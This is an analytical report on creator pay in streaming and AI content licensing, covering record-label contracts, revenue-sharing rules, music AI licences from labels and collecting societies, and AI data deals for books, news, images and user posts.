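Labels argue that they deserve their share because they pay before anyone knows whether an artist will succeed. The CMA's data gives this some support. Between 30 and 40 per cent of the major labels' active British artists were profitable, and the labels expected another 5 to 10 per cent to become profitable within five years.

An artist whose record fails does not have to pay back her advance. The CMA illustrated this with a contract that pays a 25 per cent royalty, less 3.5 per cent for the producer. The label recovers her £50,000 advance and £15,667 in recording costs from her royalties.

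| British streams a month, for ten years | When she starts receiving royalties | Her share of the label's streaming revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | Never | 24% |
| 1 million | Sixth year | 19% |
| 2 million | Third year | 20% |

Advances in effect insure artists against failure. The least successful of the three artists ends up with the largest share because her advance is larger than the royalties she earned.

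A label can still make money on an artist who never recoups, so an unrecouped balance is a poor measure of what the label has lost. The artist's debt shrinks only by her own royalties, while the label keeps the rest of the revenue from the first stream onward. If £50,000 is 24 per cent of the revenue in the first case, the label took in about £208,000 over the ten years, more than three times the £65,667 it laid out. The label also has to pay for the producer, marketing and staff, so not all of the difference is profit.

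Contracts for new artists did improve over the decade. The CMA compared the majors' contracts for more than one track.

| New multi-track contracts | 2012 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Average royalty rate | 19.7% | 23.3% |
| Average advance, in 2021 prices | £147,500 | £153,200 |
| Label owns the recordings forever | 66% | 26% |
| Minimum number of recording commitments | 3.8 | 3.0 |

The averages may somewhat overstate the improvement. The majors signed 150 of these contracts in 2012 and 110 in 2021, while deals for a single track rose from 8 to 109. If labels increasingly gave less promising artists single-track deals, the remaining contracts would look better on average even without a better offer to any individual artist. Across all the majors' British artists, including those on old contracts, the average royalty rate rose only from 25.0 to 26.3 per cent between 2017 and 2021.

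The labels' spending on finding, signing and recording artists more than doubled in real terms between 2012 and 2021, from £103 million to £235 million, while marketing spending fell from £123 million to £95 million. Combined spending rose, but it fell from 26 to 24 per cent of revenue.

Profits rose over the last five of those years. The majors' British recording businesses mostly had operating margins of 10 to 20 per cent. The CMA also compared Sony's and Warner's returns on capital with a cost of capital of about 9 per cent. The average return from 2019 to 2021 was between 10 and 20 per cent, and the CMA found no evidence of profits substantially and persistently above the cost of capital. This is only partly reassuring, because the calculation left out Universal, the largest major, whose accounts valued its assets too low to give a credible result.

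### Old debts and the 2025 principles

Artists who signed before streaming often have low royalty rates and debts to their labels that their old records will never earn back. By May 2022 all three majors had written off unrecouped balances on contracts from before 2000, and those artists began to receive streaming royalties. The labels did this voluntarily while Parliament was considering new laws, which probably made the decision easier.

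In July 2025 the labels' trade body, the BPI, announced a wider package in *Economics of Music Streaming* (2025). The British arms of Sony, Universal and Warner agreed to disregard some further unrecouped advances, help market older recordings and make it easier to renegotiate old contracts. They also promised to pay songwriters at sessions the label organises and to raise fees for session musicians. The government expected the package to bring creators tens of millions of pounds by 2030, according to Beyond the Vote (2025). Even £50 million over five years would be £10 million a year, shared among everyone the package covers.

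Creators' organisations doubted the labels' figures. The Music Producers Guild said it was "not convinced they can be substantiated" and planned to work with the government to measure the effect over twelve months. The minister responsible told Parliament that the government would monitor earnings and then decide whether to intervene further, according to Parallel Parliament's *Music Streaming* (2025).

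The clearest result since then is that artists can apply for support. The trade body BPI invited people who are or were signed to the three majors to check whether they qualify, in *Targeted support now available for UK catalogue artists, songwriters and session musicians*. Each company runs its own programme with its own rules, so it will be hard to compare how much they pay. The Council of Music Makers, an alliance of creators' groups, still wants a minimum digital royalty for every contract, whatever its date, and a rolling write-off of balances after 20 years, according to Music Week's *'A sustainable music ecosystem that truly supports creators'*.

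### Two ways to divide a subscription

Some musicians also want to change how services divide money between recordings. Most services use a pro-rata rule, under which they pool all subscription money and pay each recording according to its share of all streams. Under a user-centric rule, the service divides each subscriber's money only among the artists that subscriber played.

Suppose a service has two subscribers, and £7 of each one's fee goes to recordings. One plays only a pop star, 90 times in a month, and the other plays only a folk singer, 10 times. Under the pro-rata rule, the pop star's recordings earn £12.60 and the folk singer's earn £1.40. Under the user-centric rule, each subscriber's £7 goes only to the artist they play, so each artist's recordings earn £7.

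Compared with pro-rata, the user-centric rule pays more to artists whose fans stream relatively little and less to those whose fans stream heavily. An artist's fame matters only indirectly. *Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms* (2023) reviews simulations and other empirical studies of a switch to the user-centric rule. One found that it would reduce the dominance of superstars and favour music that listeners chose themselves over music from playlists. Another found that the two rules differ more when there are fewer streams overall. The paper supports the user-centric rule, and suggests that pro-rata made sense when services could not divide revenue by individual listener.

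A user-centric rule also limits fraud. Under pro-rata, someone who pays for one subscription and has a computer play his own song all day takes money from every other subscriber's fee. Under the user-centric rule, he could recover at most his own £7 fee. *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule* (2026) nevertheless defends pro-rata, arguing that this weakness can be overcome. The paper considers mixtures of the two rules and Spotify's threshold for sharing in revenue. It also cites earlier work showing that both artists and the service can prefer pro-rata, even though some subscribers subsidise the music that others play.

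The choice of rule would make little difference to most artists. If recordings earned £100 million in a year and streams were as concentrated as in the 2020 sample, the bottom 90 per cent of artists would share £2 million, or about £5 each. A new rule that doubled their share would give them about £10 each. Artists in the middle, with a few thousand committed fans, could gain a useful amount, but those signed to a label would receive only their contractual percentage of it. An AI service that retrieves articles or songs for individual subscribers could use either rule.

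## AI licences in music

Record labels now license their catalogues to companies whose software generates music. The best known are Suno and Udio, which turn written descriptions into songs. Universal, Sony and Warner sued both companies in 2024, accusing them of training on recordings without permission. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, the first settlement in those cases according to AP's *Universal Music and AI song tool Udio settle lawsuit* (2025). Warner settled with Udio and Suno the following month. All three settlements came with licences for future use.

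### What the labels have announced

The companies describe these deals in press releases but keep the contracts private. The table is based on announcements by Universal Music Group (2025, 2026) and Warner Music Group (2025), and on a market survey by Wolff, Sholder and Safran (2026) in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*.

| Deal | Product | Artists' consent | Public information about money |
|---|---|---|---|
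| Universal and Udio, October 2025 | Subscription service for customising, streaming and sharing songs | Opt-in | A "compensatory" settlement of unknown size |
| Warner and Udio, November 2025 | Service for creating and listening to music | Opt-in | No amount reported |
| Warner and Suno, November 2025 | New song generator, with remixing to follow | Opt-in for names, voices and songs in new AI music | Artists will share subscription revenue, at an unknown rate |
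| Universal and ElevenLabs, September 2026 | Platform for remixes and mashups | Participating artists only | A promise of fair compensation |

It is unclear whether artists will share in the money Udio paid to settle Universal's claims. Bloomberg Law's *Universal Music Settles Lawsuit With AI Startup Udio* (2025) reports that both the settlement and the new licences will compensate artists. Universal said only that the licences would bring artists and songwriters "further revenue opportunities" in addition to the settlement. Like breakage in streaming, settlement money may fall outside an ordinary royalty clause.

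Universal has also formed a partnership with Stability AI, which makes image and audio generators. *What UMG's AI Partnerships with Udio and Stability AI Mean for Artists*, by the law firm Manatt, lists what artists should find out about both deals, including when the label will credit AI income to them, how they could audit it, and whether the label will set it against their unrecouped balances.

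In a staff note quoted in Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters set to* (2026), Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, wrote that artists and songwriters would share in revenue from Suno's more than 2 million paying subscribers, but he gave no percentage. If 2 million subscribers each paid $10 a month, they would pay $240 million a year. If Suno passed 30 per cent of this to all its licensors, Warner got half of that, and Warner's contracts gave artists and songwriters 30 per cent of its part, they would receive $10.8 million. Only the number of subscribers is reported. The price and the three percentages are assumptions, and halving any one of them would halve the result.

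Warner announced the Suno deal on the same day as the sale of its concert-listings service, Songkick, to Suno. The release did not give a price. There is no evidence that the sale affected the licence terms, but artists have no claim on what Suno paid for Songkick. When a label sells a developer a company and a licence together, outsiders cannot tell how much of the total was for the music.

The announcements in the table do not mention shares in AI companies. Houghton (2026), in *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts*, writes that major labels have received equity stakes from AI companies and keep all the proceeds of their deals, but he names no source for either claim. Kyncl's note contradicts the claim about proceeds, at least regarding Warner's intentions. If labels do hold shares in AI companies, their artists could wait as long for any money from them as they did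 for the Spotify money.

Sony has been slower to settle. Sony, Universal and Warner have each licensed the start-up Klay to train its models, under what Wolff and colleagues describe as separate agreements. But on 18 September 2026 Sony and Universal filed a second suit against Suno, over 60,202 recordings, and Sony had by then also sued Udio a second time, according to The News International's *Sony Music joins AI policy group despite legal battles* (2026). The new Suno case concerns v6, the models Suno had released nine days earlier. Campbell reports in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (2026) that the labels argue Suno found a roundabout way to train them on unlicensed music.

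### Consent to train and consent to appear

Suno developed its v6 models with Warner, the music company BMG and the distributor Believe. It says it trained them from scratch on music licensed from these partners, along with data about which of two generated versions its users preferred. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music, BMG* (2026), Suno's product chief, Jack Brody, said the data included nothing from Universal or Sony.

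Warner has promised that new AI songs will use artists' and songwriters' names, images, likenesses, voices and compositions only if they opt in. The promise does not cover training on their recordings. Boisvert (2026), in *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music*, reports that neither Warner nor Suno disclosed how many songs Warner supplied or whether artists could keep theirs out. Brody said Suno had no part in choosing the songs. A singer may therefore be able to stop Suno's users from making songs with her voice while her recordings remain in the training data.

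The likely reason is that the label and the singer control different rights. A label that owns a recording can license it without asking the singer, unless her contract says otherwise. American state laws on publicity rights usually give her control over her name and voice, so the label needs her agreement before it can sell their use. Artists can also enforce those rights without their labels. On 1 September 2026, the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other artists filed a proposed class action accusing Suno of exploiting their names and likenesses without consent.

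If fans pay to remix a particular song, the service can count the remixes and credit the artists who agreed to take part. A few stars will probably receive most of that income. Training uses the whole supplied catalogue, with no similar count of each song's use, so the label has to choose how to divide the money. Brody has said it is wrong to think of the partnerships as a way to acquire data. If the labels agree, most of the money may eventually come from remixing and go only to artists who opt in.

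Songwriters have asked for a broader say. *AIM Ireland and other industry bodies call for consent to be offered* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that 29 organisations representing songwriters around the world signed a letter in June 2026 calling for stronger protections. The labels say they already ask for consent. Kyncl called the opt-in one of Warner's principles when he announced the Suno deal, and Universal later limited its ElevenLabs platform to "participating artists and songwriters", but neither commitment clearly covers training.

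The right to refuse a licence is worth most to people whose absence would hurt the product. A star can ask for a better rate, or to be paid in cash even if she still owes her label money, much as Taylor Swift did over Universal's Spotify shares. An unknown songwriter's refusal has almost no effect on the service, so the right does more to protect her wishes than to raise her income.

### The session musicians' lawsuit

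The American Federation of Musicians, the union that won a royalty on records in the 1940s, filed a lawsuit in New York in June 2026 seeking a share of AI licensing revenue. According to Law360's *Musicians Say UMG, Warner Stiffed Them On AI Licensing*, the union accuses Universal and Warner of breaking a collective agreement by licensing recordings to the AI companies Suno and Udio without paying the musicians who played on them.

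The case depends on Article 21(a) of the Sound Recording Labor Agreement. According to Houghton, the article requires labels to notify the union of a "new use" of a recording and negotiate payment for the musicians. The union argues that training a commercial model is a new use. In August the labels asked Judge Edgardo Ramos to dismiss the case, noting that the article contains no scale of payments for AI and arguing that the matter should be settled in contract talks. The union replied in September that the labels had presented AI as a threat to human creators when they sued Suno and Udio, but treated those creators as entitled to nothing once the labels had licences to sell.

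Winning would not itself set a price for the musicians' work, because the article promises them a negotiation, but it would put the union in a much stronger position to negotiate. If the case goes ahead, the labels may also have to disclose the contracts and list the recordings they supplied, which would reveal far more about AI licensing than any press release has. Session performers do not need such a lawsuit to be paid for digital radio, because Congress set aside 5 per cent for them.

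### GEMA's price and its first customer

Collecting societies are more open than labels about what they want to charge. GEMA, the German society, introduced a licensing model for generative AI in September 2024 and explains it in *Two components*. It asks any company that offers a music generator in Germany for 30 per cent of the service's net income, wherever the training took place. The model also sets a minimum royalty that rises with the amount of music the service generates.

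GEMA counts subscription fees as part of "net income", so the term appears to mean revenue, not profit. A share of profit would bring in nothing from a start-up that loses money. If a service took in €10 million in revenue in Germany, GEMA would collect €3 million. At GEMA's average cost ratio of 14.1 per cent, about €2.58 million would remain for songwriters and publishers to divide.

The minimum royalty addresses a problem that American songwriters faced when Spotify bundled music with audiobooks. A company that includes a song generator in a phone or a video editor may report almost no income from it, so a royalty of 30 per cent of that income would be very small. The company would still owe the minimum, which is linked to output.

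The 30 per cent covers both training and running the service, and GEMA does not divide it between them. The second part of the licence model covers later uses of the generated songs. When a shop plays an AI-generated track or a streaming platform carries one, GEMA wants rights holders to receive at least as much as they would for human-made music, which would stop businesses from switching to AI music just to avoid royalties. GEMA can pay the writers of a human-made track, but the money from an AI track would have to go to some or all of the people whose songs were used to train the AI. GEMA does not specify in its description how that money would be divided.

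GEMA is asking for 30 per cent, about twice the streaming rate for songs in America, which judges set at 15.1 per cent of a service's revenue by 2022. Labels would want payment for recordings on top of that. GEMA names no generative service that has agreed to its rate. Its court victories over OpenAI and Suno may persuade some companies to negotiate, but they will still try to bring the price down.

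In July 2026 GEMA launched PLAI, a dataset of around 178,000 sound files that comes with the rights to both the songs and the recordings. Its only sale so far is to Klangio, a German company whose software turns recordings into sheet music. GEMA offers the dataset to makers of tools whose output does not compete with the music they train on, which excludes song generators. It promises contributors "proportionate, appropriate remuneration" without giving a rate.

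### Sweden and Canada

In September 2025, the Swedish society STIM announced what it called the world's first collective AI licence for music. Its first licensee was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up that lets people make covers and AI-generated compositions. According to CISAC's *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence*, STIM began with a limited repertoire to test the scheme.

A STIM executive told Euronews that AI companies would pay a mix of licence fees and revenue shares under the licence, and that creators would receive "upfront value" for training. *Sweden's STIM built an ecosystem for training AI models on copyrighted music* explains that rights holders divide the fee according to the number of their works the developer uses, the size of its business and other factors. They also receive shares of later revenue, but STIM has not specified the percentages. A licensee that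 wants to sell its songs for television, radio, advertising or film needs a separate licence. None of these accounts gives the total paid to songwriters.

STIM requires licensees to use attribution technology from a neutral third party, so that it can send revenue to the songwriters whose work influenced a generated song. Its preferred provider is Sureel, whose software has to run alongside the model during training and then estimates each work's percentage influence on an output. Even if those estimates are accurate, Sureel's neutrality is now in doubt because Warner bought the company in June 2026, as Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group acquires Sureel AI* reports. Warner owns one of the largest music publishers, and its songs earn less when Sureel credits other songs with more influence. Warner may well leave the estimates alone, but other rights holders would be sensible to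 request an independent audit. STIM's rules also allow licensees to choose another provider.

Canada's society, SOCAN, is at an earlier stage. In July 2026 it approved the Canadian company Musical AI as an attribution partner. The two will explore tools for recording consent and estimating how much individual songs and recordings contribute to an AI-generated track. Hypebot's *SOCAN and Musical AI to Track (and Eventually Pay) Creators* (2026) notes that the partnership doesn't create a royalty system, so there is no rate or money to distribute yet. In September 2026, SOCAN sued Suno.

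Musical AI's software assesses the song and the recording separately. If its estimates are good enough to use, songwriters and performers would have separate claims to the money from a single output, as they do in streaming. A label that owns both copyrights and licenses them for one fee does not need to publicly divide that fee between the song and the recording.

### Whether societies may sell these licences

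A collecting society can license only the rights that its members or the law have given it, and most members joined before anyone was selling AI training rights. STIM has responded by creating a new rights category for AI, which it presents as a way to give members more control. Denmark's culture ministry went further on 8 December 2025 by approving an extended collective licence for data mining and the use of works in AI tools (Foged, 2026, *First extended collective licence approval for text and data mining*). The society that holds the approval can license works by people who never joined it.

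Nordic music societies may also be selling a licence that AI companies do not always need. Teosto's *Nordic Music CMOs Present Joint Principles for Licensing AI* (2025) reports that five societies agreed in April 2025 that AI companies need licences for training a model, providing a service based on it, and using the music it generates. According to Stim's *Position on licensing of generative AI*, the training stage includes text and data mining "if and to the extent it applies". But EU law already allows such mining of lawfully accessible works unless the owner has opted out.

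In *Licensing works for AI* (2026), Viveca Still, an adviser at Finland's finance ministry, asks whether collecting societies may extend their licences to uses that a copyright exception already permits. She considers it clear that AI companies need permission to include protected material in their output, but not for uses that an exception clearly covers. The 2014 EU directive on collecting societies requires these societies to license responsibly, and she questions whether charging for uses that need no permission meets that standard.

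If training does not require a licence, training fees would be the most vulnerable part of a Nordic licence, at least for works whose owners have not opted out. Output fees would be much safer. That would favour songwriters whose work recognisably appears in generated songs over those whose work was only used for training. Advocate General Szpunar's view that the mining exception generally extends to generative AI makes the problem more pressing, though the EU Court has not yet ruled.

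Many collecting societies struggle to find buyers for AI training licences. According to a summary of replies from EU countries seen by MLex, societies seldom license works for AI training, mostly because developers won't negotiate. The Australian society APRA AMCOS told a parliamentary committee that no major AI platform had asked to license copyright material in Australia in four years. Both accounts rely largely on rights holders, who want governments to strengthen their position. STIM, however, reports that more AI companies are looking for licensed music. These accounts can all be true, because the named buyers, Songfox and Klangio, are small music specialists, while the largest developers have more money and several are prepared to defend unlicensed training in court.

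### Eighty per cent of an unknown amount

Independent musicians usually reach streaming services through a distributor, which delivers their recordings and collects the royalties. Some distributors now sell AI licences as well. On 18 November 2026 Symphonic announced a deal with Sonilo, a start-up founded by former TikTok executives that generates soundtracks for videos. Participation is voluntary. The companies have not disclosed the price or how many artists have joined, according to Hypebot's *AI Companies Want Independent Music. This Time, They're Asking Permission* (2026).

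Symphonic publishes the terms of its general AI programme, though the Sonilo deal may differ. It pays artists 80 per cent of the net revenue it collects and keeps 20 per cent. By comparison, the major labels' new British contracts for more than one track had an average royalty rate of 23.3 per cent in 2021. The artists' shares are not fully comparable, because independent artists have normally paid for their own recordings and received no advance. When Symphonic's customer is a small label, the label receives the 80 per cent and pays its artists under their contracts.

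A good split does not help artists much if the price is low, and Symphonic guarantees no minimum. If an AI company paid $100,000 for a dataset with equal contributions from 1,000 artists, each artist would receive $80.

Artists also give up some control. An artist who joins Symphonic's programme must include everything in her account, and she can't join and leave freely while her distribution agreement lasts. Licences that Symphonic has already granted can continue after she leaves, and an AI company can't simply remove her music from a finished model. She may not have the right to join if her tracks contain samples or the work of collaborators who have not agreed.

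### What changes from streaming

In the label deals, existing contracts will probably determine most of what artists receive, as they do in streaming. An artist on an old contract with a low royalty rate and a large debt to her label gains little from AI income unless the label ignores the debt. Universal has promised to do that for proceeds from its Spotify shares, but that promise doesn't cover AI licences.

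Songwriters may be in a weaker position under AI licences than in streaming, where a collecting society pays them their half of the performance royalty directly. Universal's licence to Udio covers songs as well as recordings, and so does Warner's, according to Bloomberg Law's *Warner Music Ends IP Suit With AI Song Generator Udio* (2025). A payment under such a licence goes first to the music company, unless the contract requires part of it to go through a society. Licences from the collecting societies STIM and GEMA would still pay songwriters through a society, but so far they have attracted much smaller customers than the labels have.

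A company that owns the copyrights in both recordings and songs may also be free to decide how to divide an AI payment between them. Suppose, for illustration, that its contracts give recording artists 25 per cent and songwriters 60 per cent. It would keep $7.5 million of a $10 million fee if it treated the fee as payment for recordings, but $4 million if it treated the fee as payment for songs. Labels don't have this choice with American streaming services, because the Copyright Royalty Judges set what the services owe for songs when the parties cannot agree.

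AI has also weakened the majors' strongest bargaining position. A large streaming service needs licences from all three majors because listeners expect to find particular songs, but Suno launched its new models with music from only one. A generator needs enough good music to train on, and recordings from BMG, Believe or a distributor such as Symphonic can partly replace those of a missing major. Competition among sellers should therefore lower the price of training licences. It should lower the price of remixing licences less, because a fan who wants to remix a Taylor Swift song will not accept a substitute.

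When a licence ends, a label can withdraw its recording from a streaming service, but a model already trained on the recording keeps working. The label's best chance to bargain therefore comes before training, or when the developer wants to build a replacement model. Suno retired its old models when it launched v6, so labels may get such chances fairly often. But an artist whose distributor or label has already granted a long licence may have no say when the next chance comes.

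## AI licences for books, journalism, images and user posts

Outside music, a creator's share of an AI deal ranges from half the fee to nothing. The table lists some of the best-known arrangements, starting with the most generous.

| Seller | Creator's choice | What the creator receives |
|---|---|---|
| HarperCollins (books) | Authors opt in | $2,500 per title, half the fee |
| Le Monde (news) | Negotiated with staff unions | Journalists share a quarter of the revenue |
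| Wiley, Taylor & Francis (academic works) | Generally none | Royalties under existing contracts, if any |
| Shutterstock, Adobe (images) | Limited | Payments from a fund or a bonus scheme, often tiny per image |
| Most news publishers | None for staff | No announced share |
| Reddit (user posts) | None, short of not posting | Nothing |

### Books

In November 2024 HarperCollins became the first of the five largest American trade publishers to license books for AI training. According to Publishers Weekly's *Agents, Authors Question HarperCollins AI Deal* (2024), the buyer pays $5,000 for a three-year licence to each nonfiction title whose author agrees, and HarperCollins gives the author half. HarperCollins did not name the buyer, but Bloomberg identified it as Microsoft. The payment doesn't count against the author's royalties, so she gets cash even if her book never earned back its advance.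 If her agent takes the usual 15 per cent, she keeps $2,125, or about $700 a year.

The literary agent Robert Gottlieb told Publishers Weekly that most of his authors were uneasy about the offer, partly because they didn't know who the buyer was. He also doubted that a three-year limit meant much, since a company can't make a model forget a book when the licence ends. Mary Rasenberger, who heads the Authors Guild, was more positive. She liked the opt-in and pointed out that some authors have ten titles with HarperCollins, which would bring them $25,000.

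The Authors Guild's *AI Licensing for Authors* argues that a normal trade contract licenses a publisher to publish a book, not to sell it as training data, so the author keeps the AI rights. A publisher that sells those rights on the author's behalf is acting much like an agent, and the Guild thinks the author should usually get 75 to 85 per cent. From a $5,000 licence fee for one title, the author would get between $3,750 and $4,250. Some academic presses have offered 25 per cent, which would be $1,250.

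HarperCollins told the Guild that its terms were a one-off and set no precedent. Agents have reason to doubt this. Their American association reminded members that an early e-book royalty rate quickly became the industry standard.

Academic publishers have sold much more and asked their authors less. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) lists 73 public data deals and reports sales of $44 million by Wiley to a large technology company and $75 million by Informa, which owns Taylor & Francis. Both publishers said they would pay royalties under authors' existing contracts, but neither gave authors in general a chance to refuse. Cambridge University Press instead wrote to some 20,000 authors asking them to opt in.

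Under existing contracts, an author's share of AI licensing money can vary widely, because the contracts often set one rate for selling a book and another for licensing it to somebody else. Suppose a monograph's part of an AI deal is $100. The author gets $10 if the publisher treats the deal as a sale with a 10 per cent royalty, but $50 if it treats the deal as a sublicence that pays her half. Authors of journal articles normally receive no royalties at all, so they would get nothing from a publisher that promises to follow their contracts. Some academic authors also sign over their whole copyright. The Authors Guild accepts that their publishers have no legal duty to ask permission, but considers it unethical not to.

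Many academics have salaries and care about more than the fee. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Who Controls Knowledge in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a survey of over 850 academic book authors about AI training. Most did not oppose generative AI, but they strongly favoured consent and credit as well as payment. People with strong views are more likely to answer such a survey, so it may overstate the typical academic's concern.

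Authors' bargaining position also depends on what a developer can do without a licence. The Bookseller's *Apple accused of scanning physical books for AI training* reports an allegation in American court papers that Apple expanded a book-scanning project after finding it cheaper to buy and digitise books than to license e-books. If courts generally allow training on purchased books, as Judge Alsup did in the Anthropic case, the cost of buying and scanning a copy will limit what developers pay for the text alone. An author on a 10 per cent royalty would earn $2 from the sale of a $20 book, and nothing if the developer bought it second-hand. Publishers could still charge for legal certainty, clean files or permission to show passages to users.

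### News publishers and their reporters

News companies have some of the largest reported deals. *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace* (Price, 2026) puts News Corp's five-year agreement with OpenAI at $250 million, or $50 million a year. Amazon reportedly pays The New York Times about $20 million a year, and People Inc., a magazine group, gets at least $16 million a year from OpenAI. Thomson Reuters reported $33 million in AI licensing revenue.

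Staff reporters have no automatic claim on AI licensing payments. Jia and colleagues list 26 news deals and record revenue sharing in only two, with the AI search companies Perplexity and ProRata. Both share money with publishers, who decide how to use it. A publisher may use it to avoid layoffs, which could help reporters more than a bonus would, but nobody outside the publisher can check whether it did.

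Newsrooms can negotiate a share of licensing income, as Le Monde's did. French law entitles journalists to an "appropriate and equitable" part of what platforms pay for using press articles. Le Monde and its unions agreed on 25 per cent, and the paper applied the same rule to its 2024 deal with OpenAI. It has not published the deal's value. If OpenAI paid €4 million a year, 500 journalists would share €1 million, an average of €2,000 each. Under the same rule, some 2,000 journalists at The New York Times would share $5 million of Amazon's money, an average of $2,500 each.

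Freelancers can be in a stronger legal position than staff reporters because they own the copyright in their articles unless they sign it away. In 2001 the US Supreme Court ruled in *New York Times v. Tasini* that newspapers could not put freelancers' articles into electronic databases without permission. Freelancers eventually won a settlement worth up to $18 million. But by then publishers had begun demanding all electronic rights in new contracts, usually for no extra money. A freelancer who signs away all rights has no more claim on an AI deal than a staff reporter does.

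### What platforms already paid for news

Before AI licensing, Australia, Canada and France used new laws to push Google and Meta into paying news publishers, mainly for links and extracts in search results and social media feeds.

| Country | Payments | Division among publishers | Journalists' guaranteed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, from 2021 | Private deals, together estimated at A$200 million or more a year | Each publisher's bargaining power | None |
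| Canada, from 2024 | C$100 million a year from Google | Mainly hours worked by journalists, with a cap for broadcasters | None |
| France, from 2019 | Private deals | Bargaining by publishers, alone or in groups | An "appropriate and equitable" share, 25% at Le Monde |

Australia threatened the platforms with compulsory arbitration, and they signed private deals with publishers to avoid it. Large groups such as News Corp and Nine did well. The law set no rules on how publishers spent the money. The public broadcaster, the ABC, used its share to hire regional journalists, but other companies could add theirs to profits.

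In Canada, Google pays a single sum to a nonprofit, which divides it among news publishers and broadcasters. Broadcasters can receive at most 30 per cent, and the public broadcaster at most 7 per cent. Each publisher's payment depends mainly on how many hours its journalists work. This rewards companies for employing reporters, but the nonprofit doesn't pay the reporters directly. A fund for AI training could use the same method, because it doesn't require records of which articles people read.

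*Landmark New Report Warns That A Flawed AI Content Market is Accelerating*, the Open Markets Institute's press summary of a report on AI licensing, overstates the success of collective bargaining in Canada and Australia by calling it "proven effective". Meta has blocked news on its Canadian services since August 2023 to avoid paying, and in 2024 it said it would not renew its Australian deals. Meta could give up news because its users came mostly for other things. An AI company that wants to answer questions about current events needs news more, though perhaps not any one publisher's.

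### Images

Shutterstock sells stock photographs made by outside contributors. It has also sold image collections to AI developers, including Amazon, Apple, Google and OpenAI, for $25 million to $50 million each, according to the list by Jia and colleagues. At those prices, these four deals total at least $100 million.

Shutterstock set up a Contributor Fund in 2022 to share some of this revenue. The fund pays photographers and illustrators every six months, in proportion to how much of their work was in the datasets Shutterstock sold. Economists have since used this rule as a starting point for modelling AI payments. Contributors can opt out of future datasets. Some who compared their early payments online had received less than one cent per image. At half a cent, a photographer with 3,000 images would get $15.

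Adobe trained its Firefly image generator on its own stock library and did not let contributors opt out. In 2023 it began paying them an annual bonus based on how many images they had in the library and how often customers had licensed those images. Among contributors with the same number of images, those whose images sold more get a larger bonus. Adobe has not said how much it pays in total.

Adobe has offered far more for new material. In 2024 it offered contributors an average of nearly $3 a minute for short videos of people doing ordinary things, such as walking or using a phone. Contributors could refuse to film, whereas Adobe already had their old pictures and a contract that it believed let it train on them.

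### User posts

By early 2024, Reddit had signed data licensing contracts worth a total of $203 million over two to three years. The best-known buyer is Google, at $60 million a year. Jia and colleagues report that the people who wrote the posts got none of it.

If Reddit split Google's $60 million annual payment equally among the roughly 73 million daily users it had at the end of 2023, each would get about 82 cents. Paying only the most useful contributors would give each of them more. If Reddit gave half the money to 100,000 volunteer moderators and frequent posters, they would average $300 a year. Reddit could use votes and posting histories to choose them, though people would start writing posts for the money.

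It isn't obvious that Reddit owes its users a share, since they get a free service and most never expected payment. But they had little chance to bargain. Most wrote their posts before anyone sold such data for training chatbots, and they cannot take the posts back from a company that has a copy. When the programming site Stack Overflow announced a deal with OpenAI in 2024, some users tried to delete or deface their answers in protest. The site restored the answers and suspended some accounts.

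Jia and colleagues report that other platforms, including Google, Snap, X and Meta, have rewritten their terms of use to allow AI training, and that the US Federal Trade Commission has warned that such changes may be deceptive. Even if regulators forced platforms to ask for permission more clearly, users who objected would usually have no option but to leave.

### New marketplaces

Since 2024 more than a dozen companies have offered to sell publishers' work to AI developers. Several charge a developer each time its crawler, the program that collects web pages, requests a page. The site, or a company that protects it, recognises the crawler and sends back a price. It sends the page only if the developer pays.

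Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for about a fifth of the web, is testing this under the name Pay Per Crawl. It also blocks AI crawlers by default, according to Public Knowledge's *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War*. The start-up TollBit lets publishers set their own prices. The intention, according to Engadget's *This startup wants to be the iTunes of AI content licensing*, is that a publisher whose article contributes to a thousand AI answers should be paid a thousand times.

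Charging for crawling achieves this only if the AI company fetches the article again for every answer. If a publisher charges one cent per visit, and the company visits once, keeps a copy and uses it in a thousand answers, the publisher gets one cent. Charging one cent per use would bring in $10. IAB Tech Lab, the advertising industry's technical body, is working on a system that would charge according to how often content appears in answers.

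As with Reddit, the money goes to whoever controls the website. This is not always the person who created or owns the content (Hardinges, 2025, *Pay to Crawl*).

Other services share their own revenue with publishers. According to Public Knowledge, Perplexity pools subscription money and gives 80 per cent to the publishers in its programme. Each publisher's share depends on visits from Perplexity's Comet browser, citations in answers, and tasks in which Comet's AI assistant uses the publisher's content. ProRata, which runs its own answer engine, plans to give publishers half of its advertising revenue. It estimates how much each source contributed to an answer and pays accordingly.

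In November 2026, Yahoo became the first customer of a collective licence with a similar aim, according to *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026). Payments depend on how an AI product uses the content and whether it credits the publisher. The publisher may earn less if the product uses an article only to check a fact.

Book authors have their own marketplace, Created by Humans, which was still working out its prices in January 2025, according to Fortune (2025). The novelist Douglas Preston told the magazine that AI companies must take in books again for each new model, so licensing should bring authors a continuing income. Whether it does depends on the contract, because a company that has kept its files can reuse them for the next model without paying again, unless the licence covers only one model or has expired.

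### What the marketplaces keep

Intermediaries' fees range from nothing to half of the revenue. News/Media Alliance's *AI Licensing 101* (2025) says collecting societies worldwide keep 5 to 30 per cent, while some AI start-ups advertise 25 to 50 per cent. A licensing agent might charge a set fee, such as 10 per cent. Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, says in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Licensing Markets and Platform Power* (2026) that TollBit charges publishers nothing and ProRata takes 50 per cent. She compares cuts of 30 per cent to those of app stores and calls them a sign of monopoly power.

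These percentages cover different services. ProRata has to build and run an answer engine and sell the advertising, so its half is closer to Spotify's share of a subscription than to a broker's commission. It could be a good deal if the product attracts enough users. A marketplace that only passes on another company's payments has much less reason to charge 30 per cent. One that charges publishers nothing must earn its money elsewhere, perhaps from the AI companies, which would then have less to spend on articles.

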